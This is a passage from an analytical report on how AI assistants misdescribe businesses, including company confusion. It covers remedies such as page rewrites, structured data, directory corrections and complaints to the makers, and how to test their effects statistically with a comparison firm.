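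Pew studied searches of all kinds, and likely few were about whether to hire a particular firm. People probably take more care when buying a $40,000 solar system than when looking up a recipe. The records are also from early 2025, before many of the products in the audits existed. They support the court's view that readers often stop at the summary, but they don't measure how often customers do so when choosing a company.

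Consumer surveys can show how many people say they use AI to find or compare businesses, and repeating them each year can show whether the habit is growing. They are less reliable on how people behave. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a restaurant and someone who consults it before every purchase can both truthfully answer yes. People may also say they check an assistant's sources because that is the sensible answer. Surveys also can't establish how often assistants mislead customers about a company's identity, because customers who were misled usually don't know it.

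### From wrong answers to lost sales

A simple formula shows how the different kinds of evidence fit together:

lost sales = people who ask × share who get a wrong answer × share who believe it × share of those who would otherwise have bought.

Surveys provide evidence on the first term, the audits on the second, and browsing records some indirect evidence on the third. The fourth is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what customers would have done if they had read something else. If Wolf River's account is true, the lawsuits show that all four can be above zero for the same company, but they can't be used to estimate an average for any of them.

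If 400 people a year ask an assistant about Smith Ltd of Leeds and 5% of the answers describe the Cork firm, 20 people a year read about the wrong company. If half of them believe the answer, and one in ten of those would have bought a kitchen, the Leeds firm loses one sale a year, which it might never notice.

But errors probably cluster. If the same 5% falls entirely on one firm in ten, nine lose nothing and the tenth loses ten sales a year. That loss could force a small kitchen fitter to close in what would otherwise have been a good year. An average loss across all companies would not show this, and neither would a survey of business owners in which most respondents had never had a problem.

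The numbers in this example are invented, but an experiment could replace some of them with real ones. Researchers could give shoppers a real task, such as choosing a kitchen fitter, and randomly show them either a correct description of one firm or one that mixes in another firm's facts. The difference in how many shoppers contacted the firm would directly measure the error's effect. It would also show whether customers react to a harmless mix-up about payroll software anything like the way Wolf River's customers allegedly reacted to a lawsuit.

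## Whether a company can correct a wrong answer

A company can't edit an AI assistant's answers, but it can change its own web pages, ask others to change theirs, or complain to the assistant's maker. These remedies act on different steps in producing an answer, so one that fixes a bad search result may not correct a mistake the model learned in training.

| Remedy | Step it could affect | Limit for Smith Ltd of Leeds |
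|---|---|---|
| Clearer company pages | Retrieval, and how well the model reads the page | No effect on answers from memory until a new model trains on the page |
| Structured data (machine-readable labels in a page's code) | Search indexing, and perhaps reading | The assistant may discard the labels before the model sees the page |
| Consistent directory entries | Retrieval, and the listings behind local answers | The Cork firm's entries are also correct and will stay online |
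| Corrections at the source | Retrieval, and later training | There may be no false page to correct |
| A complaint to the maker | Any step | The maker decides whether to act |

### Clearer pages

*What Drives AI Citations?* by Chen and Koudas (2026) is the largest study of what gets a page cited. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days from small models by the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They compared pages within the same website to separate the effect of a page's wording from that of the site's popularity. Pages received about 14% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their titles matched people's questions. For example, "Smith Ltd, kitchen fitters in Leeds" matches a search for a kitchen fitter more closely than "Welcome" does.

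Wording has limited influence, though. Page properties explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while the results of ChatGPT's searches explained 32%. Every page it cited came from one of those searches. A company should therefore first check that its website allows OpenAI's search crawler, because OpenAI requires this for inclusion in ChatGPT's results.

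An assistant can cite a page and still describe the company wrongly. In *Our content testing with for LLMs* (2026), The Chancery Lane Project, a non-profit that publishes climate-related contract clauses, measured accuracy as well as citations. It put 20 fixed questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in January and again in April. Between the two rounds, it moved facts such as each clause's jurisdiction and status into the visible text. The score for finding the right clause rose from 78% to 90%, equivalent to a rise from 47 to 54 of 60 answers. But the project had no comparison site, so improvements in the models or their search tools could also explain the gain.

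Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, avoided that problem by testing different versions of the same pages with one model. Accuracy averaged 3.62 out of 5 with plain pages, 3.89 with hidden labels added, and 4.69 with rewritten pages that had a visible summary and links to related items. The researchers work for WordLift, which sells this kind of page. They acknowledge that the answer key came from the same database as the rewritten pages, which may have favoured answers that copied the new text. The search covered only pages from four participating sites, so it was a poor test of whether clearer pages stop a model from confusing two unrelated companies.

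Rewriting pages to win citations can backfire. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a test in which rewriting the body of pages for this purpose cut their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their citations by 6%. No technique in the survey consistently affected whether assistants find a page, across platforms and over time.

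### Structured data

Structured data is usually written as JSON-LD, a block of code that readers don't see. It could label "Smith Ltd" as a business and "Leeds" as its location, which might help distinguish the firm from another with the same name.

The best test of whether structured data affects citations comes from Ahrefs, the search-marketing company. Linehan (2026), in *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved*, compared those pages with 4,000 similar ones that never added it. Citations in Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, rose 43% on the changed pages but almost as much on the unchanged ones. The difference was 2.4%, and for ChatGPT it was 2.2%, both small enough to be chance. In AI Overviews the changed pages did 4.6% worse, for reasons Ahrefs couldn't explain. All the pages already had at least 100 AI Overview citations, so structured data might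 still help a kitchen fitter's page that no assistant has found. Chen and Koudas also found no significant benefit when they compared pages within the same website, although pages with structured data looked better in comparisons between different sites.

Assistants may not read the labels. In October 2025 searchVIU, a search-software firm, published a page of invented products with prices in several formats. Its *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* reports that none of five AI systems found the price that appeared only in JSON-LD, though Claude also missed the visible prices, so its result shows little about labels. By contrast, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* describes a test in which both assistants found an invented company's address in deliberately invalid labels. The two results may be compatible, because searchVIU mainly tested live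 page visits, while the other tester waited before asking, which gave search engines time to store the code. If the assistants read invalid labels as ordinary text, the company could have put its address in the page's visible text instead.

Two more favourable results are weak evidence. Search Engine Land's *Schema and AI Overviews* compared three pages, and only the one with good labels reached an AI Overview. But each page targeted a different search phrase, and Google never indexed the one without labels. Seer Interactive's *Do AI Models Reward Structured Data?* credits labels with a 12% rise in ChatGPT's visits to a travel client's site and in the client's AI visibility. But the Ahrefs study shows that even a larger rise can come almost entirely from the platform's growth.

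### Directory entries

Directory entries have a clearer route into assistants' answers. Yelp agreed in July 2026 to license its reviews and business details to OpenAI, according to Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026). Near Media's *ChatGPT Local Results Now Feature a Knowledge Panel* concludes that ChatGPT builds its panels about local businesses from several outside databases. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) reports that one marketer changed a web address in a Google Business Profile and saw it change in ChatGPT at once. If a directory lists the Leeds firm with the Cork firm's telephone number, correcting the entry takes little effort and may well fix the assistant's answer.

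Even a correct entry doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, controlled its Google Business Profile when an AI Overview declared the shop permanently closed in the summer of 2026. Weitzenkamp (2026), in *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed*, reports that at least one customer stayed away. The owner, Chanel Bush, argued with Google's chatbot for weeks. The answer became correct, then went back to "permanently closed", and at one point stated that the shop had never existed. Customers then left reviews and switched on their phones' location services in the shop to show Google that it was open. In September the answers still varied.

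### One old review of Seer Interactive

Seer Interactive has published a detailed account of its attempt to correct the claim that assistants had taken from a single negative 2018 review. Over three months, the phrase "high account manager turnover" appeared 67 times in AI answers about Seer.

Staff traced the phrase through the answers' citations. Seer Interactive's *How LLMs Amplify Brand Misconceptions & How to Address Them With GEO* reports that the same five review sites kept appearing, led by Clutch in 16% of answers and AgencySpotter in 6%. The sites carried copies of the 2018 review, which was the only review of the agency on three of them. Pages with that review were a source for 38% of 1,152 answers. If the 67 mentions come from those 1,152 answers, at most 6% of the answers repeated the phrase, so most answers that used the pages left it out. Seer believes models mistake copies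 of a review for independent confirmation, which is plausible, but it didn't test this.

Seer then published a post giving its staff retention rate, 79.2%, and describing what it does to keep people. It also asked clients for reviews for the first time. The retention figure gave assistants a recent number to quote, but it covers all staff over 12 months, so it doesn't show whether account managers were leaving in 2018.

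Seer Interactive's *How AI highlighted the 1 bad review we got in 24 years* (2026) reports that Perplexity cited the post on the day it appeared, and that the turnover claim disappeared from Perplexity's answers after two citations. The claim also disappeared from ChatGPT and AI Overviews, although neither had cited the post. Seer presents this as part of the success, but something other than the post may have removed the claim from all three.

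By February, Perplexity had almost stopped citing the post, which Seer attributes to a change in how Perplexity chose sources. The citations returned when Seer published an updated version. This is fairly good evidence that publishing the figure got it cited, but weaker evidence that publishing it removed the false impression. Seer writes that the misconception didn't come back, yet in its audit of May and June 2026, answers from several assistants mentioned complaints about turnover. Seer now calls a single post "not a durable fix" and is building one page of company facts that it can keep up to date.

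Seer could at least find the page behind the claim. The law firm Reed Smith, in a checklist co-written by Frances Hung, advises companies to correct directories, articles and old reseller pages because they can't correct the AI directly. The checklist includes no test of this advice. Correcting pages wouldn't help when no page is wrong, which seems to be the case for the trademark errors AIMCLEAR found in Claude and for answers that merge accurate pages about two firms called Smith Ltd.

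### Complaints to the makers

In July 2026 an AI Overview wrongly listed Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, as closing at the end of the month. The bakery that was closing was a different Anna Mae's, in Illinois. CTV News reports that the Ontario owner, Amanda Herrfort, explained the mistake to Google's chatbot and got a reply promising to get it fixed, and that the false text later seemed to be gone.

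A chatbot's promise doesn't show that anyone at Google received the complaint. Herrfort had also spoken to CBC News by 23 July, according to PPC Land (2026). Such coverage gave Google's search new pages saying that the Ontario bakery was staying open. The complaint, the coverage or ordinary variation between answers could each explain the correction.

Google asks users to click a thumbs-down icon and then "Report a problem", according to its *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. It told CTV News that it uses such examples to improve AI Overviews "broadly", which doesn't commit it to correcting any particular answer. In Munich, even a lawyer's letter and a completed form didn't bring a prompt correction.

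OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites individuals to request the removal of inaccurate personal information. They have to supply links to the chats, reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI may refuse. The page offers companies no equivalent, although a founder could presumably use the process for false statements about themselves. OpenAI also doesn't undertake to replace the removed information with the correct facts. Fortune (2024) reported a complaint that OpenAI had told the privacy campaigner Max Schrems it couldn't stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong birth date for him.

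Anthropic gives an email address for reporting erroneous responses from Claude. Website owners can also block their own pages from Claude's web search, according to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. Blocking would not help the Leeds firm, because it would hide the firm's own website and leave the Cork firm's in the results.

Of the four makers' reporting methods, Perplexity's suits a company best. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez asks for a link to the query, a description of the error and the expected result, and lists misinformation and outdated information among the problems to report. None of the four makers appears to publish how often a report leads to a correction.

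### Why before and after can mislead

A company that finds a wrong answer, changes its website and gets a right answer a month later cannot be sure the change was responsible, because the answer might have differed anyway. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses and found that two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. Factual answers are probably steadier.

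The models and their search results also change. Chen and Koudas found that pages' citation counts were fairly repeatable within a fortnight, but for ChatGPT, the earlier counts explained only 14% of the variation between pages of the same website ten weeks later.

Growth in the assistants' popularity can also look like success. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), Martinez studied visitors arriving from ChatGPT at Glasp, a site with hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pages. Their number grew 5.7-fold after the site optimized some of its pages, but visits to the untreated pages also grew 3.5-fold. Martinez estimates that the optimization increased traffic by a factor of 1.82, but couldn't rule out chance in a cautious check.

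Rechecking only the wrong answers adds another bias. Suppose each of 100 questions has a one-in-ten chance of getting a wrong answer every time someone asks it. A company asks them all, gets about 10 wrong answers, pays for help with those 10 and asks only those again. About nine will now be right even if the help did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives the example of patients who seek treatment when their symptoms are worst and would have improved without it. Asking all 100 questions again avoids this bias, because about 10 answers would still be wrong if the help had done nothing.

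### Three wrong answers in 20, then one

Suppose Smith Ltd asks 20 questions and gets 3 wrong answers, then rewrites its website and gets 1. The error rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the total is only 4 wrong answers in 40. If the new website made no difference and the answers are independent, those 4 could fall anywhere among the 40. The chance that at least 3 of them land in the first round is

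[C(20,3) × C(20,1) + C(20,4)] ÷ C(40,4) = 27,645 ÷ 91,390 ≈ 30%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A useless remedy would therefore look at least this good almost one time in three.

The intervals around the two rates overlap heavily. With the Wilson formula, 3 in 20 is compatible with a true error rate between 5% and 36%, and 1 in 20 with a rate between 1% and 24%. The textbook formula would put the lower end of the second interval below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that textbook intervals are unreliable for small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones.

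With 100 independent answers in each round, a fall from 15 wrong to 5 would be much better evidence, because chance would produce a fall at least that large only about 1.6% of the time. But asking the same 20 questions five times doesn't provide 100 independent answers. If an assistant gets the same three questions wrong every time, those three account for all 15 errors.

### A test a company could run

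Smith Ltd could choose a comparison firm, such as a plumber of similar size that also shares its name with a better-known company. Before seeing any answers, it would settle on ten questions about each firm, some giving only the name and others adding the town. It would also write down the correct facts about both firms and their namesakes in advance, so that a marker could recognise the Cork firm's founding year.

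With four assistants and five runs per question, each round produces 200 answers about each firm. Smith Ltd should use a new conversation for every run, ask about both firms on the same days, and record whether the assistants searched. It should then change its own pages but not the plumber's, and repeat the test a month later. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which round they came from. These results are invented, and an answer can have more than one error.

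| Answers with this result, out of 200 | Smith Ltd before | Smith Ltd after | Plumber before | Plumber after | Smith Ltd's change minus the plumber's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company confusion | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Fabrication | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Omission | 50 | 30 | 48 | 46 | −18 |
| Outdated fact | 12 | 4 | 10 | 10 | −8 |
| Non-answer | 8 | 24 | 10 | 20 | +6 |

Smith Ltd had 20 fewer confused answers after it added the new pages, but the plumber had 10 fewer with no change to its website, so the pages probably don't explain the whole fall. Non-answers rose for both firms, so the assistants may have become more cautious. Counting omissions separately from confused answers shows a fall for Smith Ltd that looks more like an effect of the new pages, because the plumber's omissions hardly changed.

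The remaining improvement of 10 confused answers is modest evidence. Four assistants and ten questions make 40 combinations, and two of these could account for the whole improvement if each changed in all five runs. Adding questions would help more than adding runs, and Martinez recommends three to five wordings of each question. More comparison firms would also help, because a new directory page about the plumber could distort the result.

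An AI visibility firm could run a much stronger test than any single client. It could take 100 clients whose names assistants confuse with other companies, choose 50 at random to receive its service now, and serve the other 50 three months later. If it questioned the assistants about all 100 before and after those three months, model updates and regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally. LLM Listed, which sells a correction service, could do this with its own customers. No AI visibility firm seems to have published such a test for company confusion.
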